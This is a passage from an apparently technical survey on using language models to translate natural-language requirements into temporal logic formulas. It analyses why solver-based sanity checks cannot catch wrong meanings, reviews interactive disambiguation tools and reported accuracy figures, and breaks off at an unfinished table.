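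**Dropped clauses.** Dropping an obligation, such as the logging in "granted and logged", weakens the formula. Dropping a condition strengthens it, and a realizability check can then catch the error if another formula depends on the same condition. For example, G(req ∧ authorized → F grant) and G(grant → authorized) are realizable together when the environment sets "authorized". If the translation drops "authorized" from the first formula, the environment can send unauthorized requests forever, and the system must violate one of the two formulas.

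These categories are based on people's mistakes, but language models make many of the same ones. Danso and colleagues found that the main cause of wrong translations was temporal operators with the wrong scope. The models also confused G with F and made precedence errors. The researchers tested for implication in both directions between each model's formula and the reference. The paper describes a slight tendency to over-specify, but its averages show the opposite, with about 10% of translations strictly weaker than the reference and 7% strictly stronger.

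### Requirements that the translator leaves out

A translator may also skip a requirement entirely. This has the same effect on the rest of the set as replacing the formula with "true", the weakest formula, so satisfiability and realizability checks can't detect the omission. A validity check would flag "true" if it were in the set, but an omission leaves no formula to test. Without G(req → F grant), a system that never grants meets the specification, and without the companion formula that limits grants, so does a system that grants at every step.

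An omission also makes the remaining formulas harder to check. With the companion present, the checks flag five of the seven wrong translations in the first table. Without it, they flag only G(req → F req) and G(req ∧ F grant), and miss G F grant, G(req → X grant) and G(grant → F req).

A program can compare the number of sentences with the number of formulas, but one sentence may need several formulas and another none. Linking each formula to its source sentence is more reliable and would show which sentences have no translation. Both methods need the original document, and neither can find a requirement that its author never wrote down.

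## Why can no such check tell that a well-formed formula says the wrong thing?

A sanity check computes its verdict from the formula, sometimes together with companion formulas, a division of the atoms or a model of the system. It doesn't take the requirement as input, so a formula that is right for one requirement and wrong for another gets the same verdict for both.

### The argument

If a translator returns G(req → F grant) for both "every request is eventually granted" and "every request is eventually cancelled", the check receives the same input in both cases. It must therefore either reject the correct translation of the first sentence or miss the error in the second. A faster or more thorough solver doesn't change this.

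Let T be the set of all formulas that correctly translate at least one requirement an author might sensibly write. A check that never rejects a correct translation must accept every formula in T. It can therefore catch a wrong formula only if that formula is outside T, meaning that it correctly translates no sensible requirement.

T is very large. Every formula correctly translates the English sentence you get by reading it aloud, so it falls outside T only if nobody would want what that sentence requires. Contradictions and tautologies are the clearest cases. The tests for them assume that no author wants a requirement that is impossible to meet or that requires nothing. Realizability is less clear-cut. As in the bus arbiter example, a correct translation can be unrealizable because its author left out an assumption, so a realizability check catches more errors but also raises some false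 alarms.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) treats each instruction and the formula its user intends as a random pair, and defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the intended formula. Computing this requires both formulas, but a sanity check is given only the translator's output.

### Different meanings, identical verdicts

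Some errors are provably undetectable by particular checks. The simplest such error is negating the whole formula. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so φ is non-trivial (neither valid nor unsatisfiable) exactly when ¬φ is. A filter that tests only for non-triviality, like the one in Quansah and Bonnah's translator, therefore can't distinguish a requirement from its opposite.

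A realizability check can sometimes detect that a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. If a model is asked for "every request is eventually granted" but writes the opposite, F(req ∧ G ¬grant), "some request is never granted", the check fails because the environment may never send a request. But if a valve is an output, the check can't detect that a model wrote "the valve opens at some point" instead of "the valve never opens", because both are realizable.

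Swapping two atoms throughout a specification doesn't change any verdict that reduces to satisfiability, including validity, consistency and redundancy. If the two atoms are also exchanged at every step of a trace, the new trace satisfies the swapped formulas exactly when the old one satisfied the originals. The swapped formulas are therefore satisfiable exactly when the originals are. If both atoms are inputs or both are outputs, a winning strategy also carries over, so the realizability verdict doesn't change either. It can change if one atom is an input and the other an output. For example, if req is an input and grant is an output, G F grant is realizable but G F req is not.

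The same reasoning applies to a flipped atom, one that the translator negates wherever it occurs, because whoever controls the atom can play the opposite value at each step.

| Change | Original | After the change | Verdicts that can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the formula | G(req → F grant): every request is eventually granted | F(req ∧ G ¬grant): some request is never granted | Non-triviality |
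| Flip an atom throughout | G ¬start: the unit never starts a session | G start: the unit starts a session at every step | Satisfiability, validity, consistency, redundancy, realizability |
| Swap two outputs throughout | G(req → F grant) and G ¬cancel: requests are granted and nothing is cancelled | G(req → F cancel) and G ¬grant: requests are cancelled and nothing is granted | Satisfiability, validity, consistency, redundancy, realizability |

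The middle row is the same kind of mistake that ARSENAL made when it dropped "never" from the sentence about the radio unit.

The number of indistinguishable specifications grows quickly with the number of outputs. Five outputs can exchange names in 5! = 120 ways, and there are 2⁵ = 32 subsets of them to flip, so 3,840 versions get identical verdicts on every check in the last two rows. Some may be equivalent, but if the document treats the outputs differently, most are wrong.

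Swaps like this can arise when a translator matches phrases to a fixed list of atoms, a step called grounding. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, measured grounding with three small OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4.1-mini. The best results were 82.3% of phrases grounded correctly in a search-and-rescue setting, 69.5% in a traffic-light setting and 34.4% in a warehouse with 80 kinds of object. Newer models probably do better. If a translator makes the same grounding mistake in every formula, it produces a renamed specification, and the checks give the same results for it as for the correct one.

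### Can companion formulas supply the missing intent?

Requirements usually come in documents, so the formulas for the other requirements in a document reflect some of what the author wanted. A check on the whole set compares each sentence's translation with the others, and this exposed several of the errors described in the previous section.

The comparison depends on the other formulas being right, or at least wrong in different ways. Usually one model translates the whole document with one prompt and one list of atoms, so a misreading is likely to recur. For example, a document might require every request to be followed by a grant, and every grant by a log entry, where "followed by" means at a later step. If the model reads it as "at the same step", it writes G(req → grant) and G(grant → log). Both formulas are wrong, but they are consistent, realizable and free of redundancy.

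Translating the companions independently would reduce this problem but not remove it, because errors that only weaken a specification never cause a conflict, however many companions there are. The general argument also applies to whole sets of formulas, since a set can be right for one document and wrong for another.

### Will a failed proof expose the mistake later?

A wrong formula may pass the sanity checks and then fail when a model checker compares it with the design. The design reflects its builders' knowledge of what the system was for, and the sanity checks don't use that information.

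A failure doesn't show where the fault lies, though. *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SynthTL, a tool that splits a long hardware specification into small pieces, has a model translate each piece in several ways, and asks a person to approve the pieces. It then searches the combinations for one that the design satisfies. If there is none, the design may contain a bug, the person may have approved a bad reading of an ambiguous sentence, or both. SynthTL flags the pieces that contribute to the failing clauses, which narrows the search for the fault.

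If several combinations hold, SynthTL returns the most restrictive ones by default. This is a sensible defence against formulas that are too weak, but it relies on the design to determine which reading is right. The tests, on Arm's AMBA AHB bus protocol, used a correct hand-written formalization in place of the design. With a faulty design, the search could settle on a reading that allows the fault.

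Later proofs can succeed even when a formula is too weak, which is the main difficulty with relying on them. If φ′ is weaker than the intended formula, every correct design satisfies it, but a faulty design may satisfy it too, and then the proof succeeds despite the fault. Program verification has the same problem. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a language model's specification for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The specification covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter. The verifier OpenJML accepted it, and also accepted the specification "true", which requires nothing.

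Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a similar example. If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Their test set contains 182 faulty pairings of a requirement with a contract in the verification language Dafny, and all 182 contracts verify. The designers chose only pairings that verify, so this isn't a measured failure rate, but it does show that a verifier can accept many kinds of unfaithful contract.

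The design can also cause the error. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. Most of the faulty specifications failed verification, which is the useful outcome. When a faulty specification passed, the model had more often copied the program's mistake into it than written something too weak. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that was both well formed and consistent with the requirement. A later proof is therefore better evidence if the translator hasn't seen the design.

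### Are unusual formulas suspect?

A program could compare each formula with a large collection of past specifications and flag those that hardly anyone would want, such as the weak formula F(req → grant) from the previous section. This can help, but it relies on statistics about what authors usually want. It would also flag rare requirements that are correct, and it would accept G(req → F cancel), which has one of the most common shapes.

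Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, show how far statistics can go. Their method leaves the translator alone and decides whether to accept or withhold each formula. It first computes a suspicion score between 0 and 1 as the average of two signals:

1. A model turns the formula back into English without seeing the instruction, and a second model rates how well the result agrees with the instruction.
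2. The translator translates the same instruction several times, and a program finds the largest group of equivalent formulas. If 6 of 10 belong to that group, the signal is 0.4.

The second signal detects hesitation. A translator that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score on it.

The method then sets a threshold using n past translations whose reference formulas are known. For a risk budget α, it picks the largest threshold that satisfies

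(n / (n + 1)) · R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the share of past translations that the threshold would accept and that are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of a new translation being both accepted and wrong is then at most α, averaged over possible samples. The proof requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. With 99 past cases, the smallest budget that the method can certify is 1%.

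The guarantee is weaker than it may appear because it covers all instructions, including those for which the method withholds the formula. Suppose a translator is wrong 20% of the time and the budget is 5%. With a perfect score, the method could accept 85% of translations. With a worthless score, it could still meet the budget by accepting a random 25%, of which a fifth would be wrong, so an accepted formula would be no more likely to be correct than any other.

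The quality of the score therefore matters, and it varied in the experiments. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a wrong translation is scored as more suspicious than a right one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numbers and time limits, back-translation reached 0.634 and repeated translation 0.655. On a different translator's output in a logic for spatial relations, both methods reached about 0.87.

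The guarantee depends on information in the reference formulas, which were written or approved by people who knew what the instructions meant. Without these formulas, there would be no basis for setting the threshold.

### Can a model compare the text with the formula?

The argument above doesn't apply to a language model that receives both the requirement and the formula, because it can return different verdicts on the same formula for different requirements. But comparing the two is no longer a sanity check, and the model's verdict is an estimate, not a proof like a solver's.

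Amster and colleagues tested such a judge on 3,234 pairings of a requirement with a program contract or a mathematical theorem statement. None were temporal formulas, but the task is the same. They scored it by macro recall, the average of the share of faithful pairings it accepts and the share of unfaithful pairings it rejects. A single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. On Dafny contracts, it rejected 20% of the faithful ones and missed a quarter of the cases in which the fault lay in the requirement's wording.

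They attribute part of this to suggestion, since a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to read the specification as describing sorting. In their tool, claimcheck, one model describes the formal text in English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the contract dropped the last element instead. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", which made the mismatch easy to see.

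| What the judge compares | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and formal text, in one call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Requirement and a blind English description | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the scores by 0.8 to 3.0 points, which fits the explanation. The two-step method also helped less with stronger judges. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal text, the strongest judge did about as well with a single call and the list.

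Even a perfect judge of this kind would compare the formula only with the written sentence. If the author wrote "followed by" with a particular delay in mind, no comparison can recover that delay, because the sentence doesn't state it. The author, or someone who knows what the author wants, has to supply the missing information. Researchers have tried collecting it as example traces, answers to questions about traces, and corrections to an English restatement.

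### Traces that come with the requirement

English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench, a set of sentences that each come with a reference formula, a trace that satisfies the formula and a trace that violates it. They started from 43 pairs of sentence and formula patterns, 36 of them from an earlier benchmark, and wrote a matching pair of trace patterns for each. A program fills the patterns with actions and objects from the three settings mentioned earlier.

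A translation passes if it is true on the first trace and false on the second. Two traces can detect some of the errors that every sanity check misses, such as the negation of a correct formula, which fails on both. The table below applies the idea to the running example with three hand-made traces, in which nothing happens except the events named.

| Formula | Request at 0, grant at 1 | Request at 0, no grant | Request at 0, grant at 1, request at 2 |
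|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F grant), as intended | True | False | False |
| F(req ∧ G ¬grant), the negation | False | True | True |
| G(req → F cancel) | False | False | False |
| req → F grant, missing G | True | False | True |
| G(req → X grant) | True | False | False |

The first two traces expose the negation and the wrong atom, but only the third exposes the missing G. The last formula agrees with the intended one on all three, so exposing it requires another trace, with a grant two steps after the request. Any finite list of traces leaves some wrong formulas undetected, so it matters which traces the author supplies.

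English and colleagues tested three translation tools this way. The best, NL2TL, gave the following results with the better of two grounding prompts.

| Setting | Right on the satisfying trace | Right on the violating trace | Right on both | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 75.0% | 79.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 80.2% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| Warehouse | 71.4% | 74.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

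The last two columns are almost the same, and for the other two tools they are identical. English and colleagues take this as support for using traces in place of reference formulas. But the errors here were easy for traces to catch. When someone had already marked the atoms, NL2TL chose the right operators for every sentence in these settings, so its remaining mistakes were wrong atoms. A formula about the wrong atoms usually has the same truth value on both traces, because neither trace mentions them, so it fails one of the two tests. The figures fit this explanation, since every formula in all three settings was right on at least one trace. They don't show that two traces would expose a missing G or a misplaced bracket.

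The traces in VLTL-Bench also come from someone who already knew the right formula. In practice the author would have to write them and need some idea of which mistakes to guard against.

### Traces that separate the candidates

A solver can choose the traces instead. If two candidate formulas φ₁ and φ₂ are not equivalent, some trace satisfies one and violates the other, and a solver finds it by checking whether (φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂) is satisfiable. The author then only has to say whether the system may behave that way, and either answer eliminates a candidate.

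An earlier tool, LTLTalk, works on one pair of candidates at a time, so it may need n − 1 questions for n candidates. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present ARTEMIS, a tool from Stanford and NASA Ames that needs far fewer. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the requirement into fragments and gives several readings of each in a restricted English, such as FRET's. An aviation requirement about sensor limits yields the fragments "exceeding sensor limits" and "shall latch an autopilot pullup". The first could mean "upon limit" (when the limit is first exceeded) or "whenever limit" (at every step at which it is exceeded).
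2. The user confirms that the fragments together preserve the whole requirement. This can catch a dropped clause. In one example, the user rejects a split that has lost the condition that the pilot is not in control.
3. For each fragment, a program derives a small formula for every reading, using only that fragment's own atoms. Questions about the pullup then show only whether a pullup is happening at each step.
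4. A solver looks for a trace that about half of the remaining readings allow. Whether the user accepts or rejects it, about half of the readings disappear.

Three questions were enough to choose among the nine readings of the pullup fragment. For most sets of candidates, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the set's size. But if no two candidates share a trace, one answer may eliminate only one of them.

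The evaluation used 218 requirements from five sources, including a mechanical ventilator, an autopilot and robots for nuclear sites, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as translators. For three of the five sets, domain experts listed every formula they considered a plausible reading, and one ventilator requirement had 64 such formulas. For each requirement, every method produced ten candidates and succeeded if at least one was plausible. The baselines included direct prompting, prompting with a list of formula templates, two fine-tuned models, SynthTL and an interactive translator named nl2spec. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best baseline with Gemini and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. On one of the smaller sets, it succeeded only 1.08 times as often with one model and had no advantage with the other.

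| Effort to reach one formula | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces for any requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average trace length, in steps | 2.61 | 3.1 |
| Average time to generate traces | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |

On average LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidates. ARTEMIS's slowest requirement took about 40 minutes of computing.

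A program, not a person, answered these questions by accepting or rejecting each trace according to an expert's formula, so the results show how many questions were asked but not how often people would answer them wrongly. A single wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. Mendoza and colleagues report that people find traces easier to judge than formulas, and ARTEMIS's traces were short, averaging 3.33 atoms.

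A harder limit is that distinguishing traces only help a user choose among the existing candidates. The researchers let Gemini generate up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement, and for 14.22% of requirements none was plausible. For the comparison in the table, they added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a plausible one was always available. Without those formulas, a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula, because ARTEMIS stops asking about a fragment once one reading remains. Showing the user one trace that the last reading allows and one that it forbids would give some protection.

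### Reading the formula back to its author

The restatement method doesn't need a list of candidates. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) applies it to signal temporal logic, in which F[0,300] means "at some time in the next 300 seconds" and G[0,300] means "throughout the next 300 seconds". A translator writes a formula, and a separate back-translator that sees only the formula describes it in English. The user then accepts the description or corrects it in ordinary language. This repeats for at most ten rounds.

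In one run, the requirement was that a projector's blackout blind stay closed for the next five minutes. The translator wrote F[0,300] with the atom for a closed blind. This formula is weaker than the intended one and passes every sanity check. The description read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that the blind had to stay closed throughout, and the translator changed F to G.

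Ye and Yin tested seven of Alibaba's Qwen models on 500 requirements written by experts. The experts had paired 122 of them with a wrong formula, and 43 requirements lacked something that a formula needs, such as a threshold or a time limit. Another model played the user.

| Translator | Right at the first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Average corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
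| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

Ye and Yin call the third column accuracy, but it counts formulas that the automatic judge accepted. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629, or 99.2%, so the acceptance rate is probably close to the accuracy. The judge was reliable because it used the same separation as claimcheck. It agreed with experts on 398 of 400 cases, while two models that compared the text with the formula directly agreed with experts on 92.8% and 94.4% of a different set of 500. One of those two models got only 14 of 42 cases with nested operators right.

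The corrections helped because they contained information about the author's intent. When Ye and Yin told the 7B model only that its formula was wrong, its accuracy on a smaller test set was 50.0%, compared with 76.0% with specific corrections. The loop also depends on accepting only good formulas. When Ye and Yin made the judge wrongly accept 10% of bad ones, the 7B model's acceptance rate rose to 92.0%, while its true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%.

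People then played the user for 40 requirements with all seven models. They accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. The paper doesn't report whether experts agreed with what they accepted, and a tired or hasty reader could make the same kind of error as the faulty judge.

Restating a formula in English can also bring back the ambiguity that the formula had removed. G(req → F grant) and G(req → X F grant) differ on whether a grant in the same step as the request counts, yet "every request is eventually granted" naturally describes both. An author who reads that description will accept either formula. A trace with one request and one grant, both at step 0, would make the author choose, because it satisfies only the first formula.

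## What share of real translation errors do the checks catch?

The most direct measurement comes from Quansah and Bonnah's tests of their translator, NeuroNL2LTL. A parser, a satisfiability test and a validity test together caught either 19% or 28% of its wrong translations, depending on which of their tables one uses. The other wrong formulas parsed and were neither contradictions nor tautologies, but didn't mean the same as the reference.

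### The VERIFY corpus

The test set was a tenth of VERIFY, a corpus of more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and home automation. Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026), in *VERIFY*, describe how they built it backwards, from formula to sentence:

1. A program assembled random formulas from eight atoms, named p to w, and removed duplicates.
2. Spot filtered out formulas that were malformed, unsatisfiable or tautologies.
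3. Fixed rules turned each formula into the restricted English that NeuroNL2LTL also uses.
4. The language model DeepSeek-R1 gave each atom a meaning in one of the fields, such as "door locked", and described the formula in ordinary English.

The original formula then served as the reference for its sentence. The team read 10,000 of the results and found errors in fewer than 1%. A second language model judged a larger sample and approved more than 97%.

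These requirements are stranger than those in an engineering document because they began as random formulas rather than as something an engineer wanted. Their sentences average 55 words, and many contain several nested conditions.

### Accuracy and pass rates

NeuroNL2LTL translated each sentence into a formula, given the definitions of its atoms. Spot then checked the formula and compared it with the reference, and the two were equivalent for 27.8% of the requirements.

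Far more formulas passed the checks. Of all outputs, 93.7% parsed. Of those, 96.8% were satisfiable, and 95.4% of the satisfiable ones were not tautologies. Multiplying the three gives a pass rate of 86.5%, close to the 86.2% that Quansah and Bonnah report. The same calculation for each level of complexity shows that formulas with more levels in their syntax trees fail more often.

| Depth | Share of the corpus | Outputs that pass every check |
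|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 31% | 91.8% |
| 5–8 | 42% | 88.7% |
| 9–12 | 19% | 82.4% |
| 13 or more | 8% | 74.9% |

The running example, G(req → F grant), belongs in the top row.

The pass rate on the checks follows accuracy only loosely. In an experiment that removed the atom definitions, the share of correct translations fell by nearly a third, from 27.8% to 19.3%, but the pass rate fell just slightly, from 86.5% to 84.7%.

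### Two tables that disagree

All the references in VERIFY had passed Spot's filter, so a translation equivalent to its reference must pass too. Every translation that fails is therefore wrong, and the share of errors caught is the failure rate divided by the error rate. About 14% of outputs failed and 72.2% were wrong, so the checks caught about 19% of the errors.

Quansah and Bonnah report a higher figure. Of the wrong translations they classified, 8.7% didn't parse, 12.3% were unsatisfiable and 7.4% were tautologies, for a total of 28.4%. The remaining 71.6% went undetected.

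| | From the pass rates | From the error classification |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 6.3% of outputs | 6.3% of outputs |
| Unsatisfiable | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Tautology | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Fails some check | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| Share of errors caught | 19% | 28% |

The parsing figures agree exactly, and most of the gap is in the unsatisfiable formulas. The paper doesn't explain why the two counts differ. The classification may cover the model's first attempts, before a repair program fixed some of them, but the paper reports that only 10.5% of outputs needed repair, which fits neither column. The 19% is the safer figure because it is based on the pass rate that the paper reports throughout.

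The checks probably catch a smaller share of errors in simple requirements than either overall average. Quansah and colleagues measured the accuracy of a different translator, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, at different formula depths. It got 35.4% right at depths 1 to 4 and 15.2% at depth 13 or more. If NeuroNL2LTL's accuracy fell in the same way, the checks would catch about 13% of errors on the shallowest formulas and about 30% on the deepest. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two translators, but most requirements that engineers write would be closer to the shallow end.

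### What a pass is worth

Suppose a translator is right with probability a, and the checks catch a share c of its errors without ever rejecting a correct translation. The probability that a passing formula is right is then

a / (1 − c(1 − a))

For NeuroNL2LTL, a is 0.278, so about 28% of the formulas are correct before the checks. If the checks catch 19% of the wrong formulas (c = 0.19), about 32% of the formulas that pass are correct. If they catch 28% (c = 0.28), 35% are correct. In either case, about two in three of the formulas that pass are wrong.

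The share of errors caught also depends on the translator. The table below covers only the parser, because the papers don't report the other checks for every system. The GPT-4o and Claude results are for prompts with five worked examples, and DeepSeek Coder is the best of the models that Quansah and colleagues fine-tuned on VERIFY.

| Translator | Equivalent to the reference | Parses | Errors caught by the parser | Right, if it parses |
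|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 78.2% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.4% | 79.8% | 24% | 19% |
| DeepSeek Coder, fine-tuned | 31.5% | 74.2% | 38% | 42% |
| NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% | 93.7% | 9% | 30% |

DeepSeek Coder had the lowest parse rate of the four, but its formulas that parsed were the most likely to be right. More of its mistakes were ones a parser can detect. The comparison with NeuroNL2LTL is approximate because the two papers may have used different test splits. It still shows why a high pass rate is a poor reason to prefer a translator, especially one that was rewarded for passing during training, as NeuroNL2LTL was.

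Quansah and Bonnah found that general-purpose models also often used atoms that weren't in the list they had received. A much simpler check could catch this mistake without a solver by comparing the names in a formula with the names in the list. It can't catch a formula that uses a listed atom in the wrong place.

### What the undetected errors look like

Quansah and Bonnah sorted 100 of the undetected errors by hand.

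| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope: operators nested in the wrong order | 41% |
| Wrong temporal operator, such as U for W | 28% |
| Wrong, missing or invented atom | 17% |
| Atom that doesn't fit the definitions supplied | 9% |
| Other | 5% |

Their example of a scope error is (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). On a trace where p is true at step 0, q first becomes true at step 1 and r is never true, the intended formula holds because q is false at step 0, which makes q → r true there. The wrong formula fails because p U q is true at step 0 and r is false.

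The wrong formula, (p U q) → r, is strictly stronger than the intended one, p U (q → r). If the wrong formula holds, then at step 0 either r is true or q is false, and either is enough to satisfy the intended one. A validity check therefore can't catch the error, and the wrong formula also passes a satisfiability check.

Testing the formula alone for realizability would also give the same verdict for both formulas, however an engineer divides the atoms between the system and its environment. If the system controls r, it can satisfy both by making r true at step 0. If it controls q but not r, it can satisfy both by keeping q false. If it controls neither, the environment can violate both by keeping q true and r false forever. Only a companion formula could separate them.

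One reason for caution about these causes is that the counts may come from a different translator. Quansah and colleagues sorted 100 errors from the fine-tuned Llama 3 model and got the same split of 41, 28, 17, 9 and 5, except that their last category is unparseable output. Samples from two translators are unlikely to have identical counts, so one table may repeat the other's figures. If the counts come from the Llama model, they include a few errors that a parser would catch. Danso and colleagues also found that wrong scope was the main cause, which independently supports that part of the finding.

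The restricted English may also cause some of the scope errors. Its published rules contain no brackets, so p ∧ (q ∨ r) and (p ∧ q) ∨ r both become "p and q or r". The sample records in the VERIFY paper have no brackets either. Quansah and Bonnah report that 15 million formulas kept their meaning when a program converted them to restricted English and back, so their software may mark the grouping in a way the rules don't show. If the training data lacked that marking, the model had no reliable way to learn where a clause ends.

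### Errors that are too weak and errors that are too strong

Danso and colleagues tested general-purpose models on simpler, human-written requirements, 306 from the *Little Tricky Logic* study and 141 from textbooks, and supplied the atoms for each. They compared three prompts: a short one, a long one with the grammar and meaning of LTL, and one that asked for the formula as Python code built from a fixed set of components. They tried each prompt with no examples, with three examples, and with a request for the model to revise its own answer once. They then used NuSMV to check whether the output and the reference formula implied each other.

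On average, 24.4% of the outputs were equivalent to the reference. The Python format did best, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro reaching 61% to 64%, though more than a third of their formulas were still wrong. The team attributes the gain partly to the models' familiarity with Python and partly to the fixed components, which leave fewer chances to misplace operators.

The 24.4% average is probably too low. About half of all outputs were malformed or otherwise impossible to compare, and these came mostly from Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For these two models, the detailed results list up to 875 outputs per set-up, roughly half of them not comparable. That total is almost twice the number of requirements, which suggests a fault in the evaluation, though the paper doesn't mention one. With the long prompt and three examples, GPT-4o had only 11 outputs that couldn't be compared,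 and it matched the reference 53% of the time. Claude Sonnet matched it 28% of the time in the same set-up, or 56% if we count only comparable outputs.

Danso and colleagues didn't run any sanity checks, so their results don't show what share of errors the checks would catch. But the implication tests show the direction of each error, and that direction limits which errors the checks could catch. On average, slightly more outputs were too weak than too strong. The team also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, on 56 of the *Little Tricky Logic* requirements. Their percentages convert to these counts.

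| Prompt | Comparable outputs | Right | Too weak | Too strong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 52 | 28 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| No examples | 54 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| No examples, one revision | 53 | 27 | 14 | 4 | 8 |

The three runs contain 79 errors, of which 37 are too weak, 15 are too strong and 27 are neither. If the references are sound, the rule for weaker and stronger errors implies that satisfiability and realizability checks cannot catch the 37 weak formulas, and that a validity check cannot catch the 15 strong ones. A realizability check might catch the other 27, but satisfiability and validity checks cannot, because an unsatisfiable formula would imply its reference and a valid formula would be implied by its reference.

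So even a realizability check could have caught at most 42 of the 79 errors. The true number would be smaller, since many formulas that are too strong are still realizable. Replacing G with F, which Danso and colleagues saw repeatedly, usually produces an error that the check can't detect.

These counts may have "too weak" and "too strong" reversed. They follow the definitions in the paper by Danso and colleagues, but the paper's text describes a tendency to over-specify, and the legend of its summary table swaps the names of the two measures. If the legend is right and the definitions are wrong, the two columns change places, and a realizability check could catch up to 64 of the 79 errors instead of 42. Anyone who plans to rely on a realizability check should first use the raw outputs to determine which is right.

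### Filtered references, ambiguous sentences and older models

The checks would raise more false alarms on real documents than on VERIFY, because the filter on VERIFY's references rules out those caused by faulty requirements. The share of errors caught might also differ, since a random formula can be mistranslated in different ways than a typical engineering requirement.

Ambiguity in English lowers the translators' measured accuracy. Quansah and colleagues note that "until" can mean either U or W. The equivalence test accepts only the reading used in the reference. Operator errors make up 28% of the undetected errors in the hand-sorted sample. If all the operator errors were defensible readings, NeuroNL2LTL's accuracy would be about 44% instead of 28%, and a formula that passed the checks would be right about half the time.

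Repeated formulas in the corpus may also inflate the translators' scores. VERIFY has about 15,900 distinct formulas, and most appear about 13 times, once for each field. The papers describe splitting the data by depth or by field and don't mention keeping copies of a formula together, so a translator may have seen many of the test formulas in training, paired with different sentences.

The models are also old. NeuroNL2LTL builds on Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, and the general-purpose models in its comparison date from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in any of the three papers, came out in September 2025. Given the atoms but no examples, it translated 56 lightly reworded security requirements from VERIFY. Of the 32 outputs that could be compared with the reference, 17 (53%) matched. That is well above the 15.4% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the full test set,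 but the sample is small and leaves out the other 24 requirements.

None of the three papers tests a model released in 2026, so they don't show what share of a current frontier model's errors the checks would catch. Accuracy can now be much higher on easier data, and in Ye and Yin's tests Qwen3.8-Max translated 88.6% of the requirements correctly at the first attempt. If the checks caught 19% of such a model's errors, passing them would raise the probability that a formula is correct from about 89% to 91%. But a better model may write fewer contradictions and tautologies, which would make the gain smaller.

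The three papers also don't measure how many translation errors a realizability or vacuity check catches. Researchers couldn't use VERIFY in its present form to measure this for realizability, because it doesn't divide the atoms into inputs and outputs. They also couldn't use it to test consistency or redundancy, because it doesn't group formulas into documents.

A test for inherent vacuity would flag some translations that match their references exactly, because some of VERIFY's references contain parts that do nothing, such as s → s. In one security example, the atom w stands for "access granted" and occurs only in w ↔ w, which is always true. The test would flag both that reference and a perfect reproduction of it. Mali and Karfa's count of vacuous hardware assertions doesn't give the share of errors caught, because it doesn't show how many of those assertions were mistranslations or how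 many wrong ones passed.

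## What happens when check results are used to repair or train the translator?

A program can respond to a failed check by sending the error message or the unsatisfiable core back to the model and asking for another formula, by editing the formula directly, or by lowering the model's reward during training. All three are meant to make more formulas pass, but that doesn't mean more will be right, because the verdict contains no information about the requirement.

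### Asking the model again

Andresel and colleagues measured how much an error message helps. They translated 70 requirements with four small models, switching four parts of their toolchain on and off: a description of the LTL grammar in the prompt, a decoder that blocks ungrammatical tokens, retrieved examples, and parser messages after a failed attempt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B's output parsed and how often each model's formula was equivalent to the expected one.

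| Parts switched on | Qwen 14B parses | Qwen 14B right | Mistral-Nemo 12B right | Mistral 7B right | Phi-3-mini 4B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
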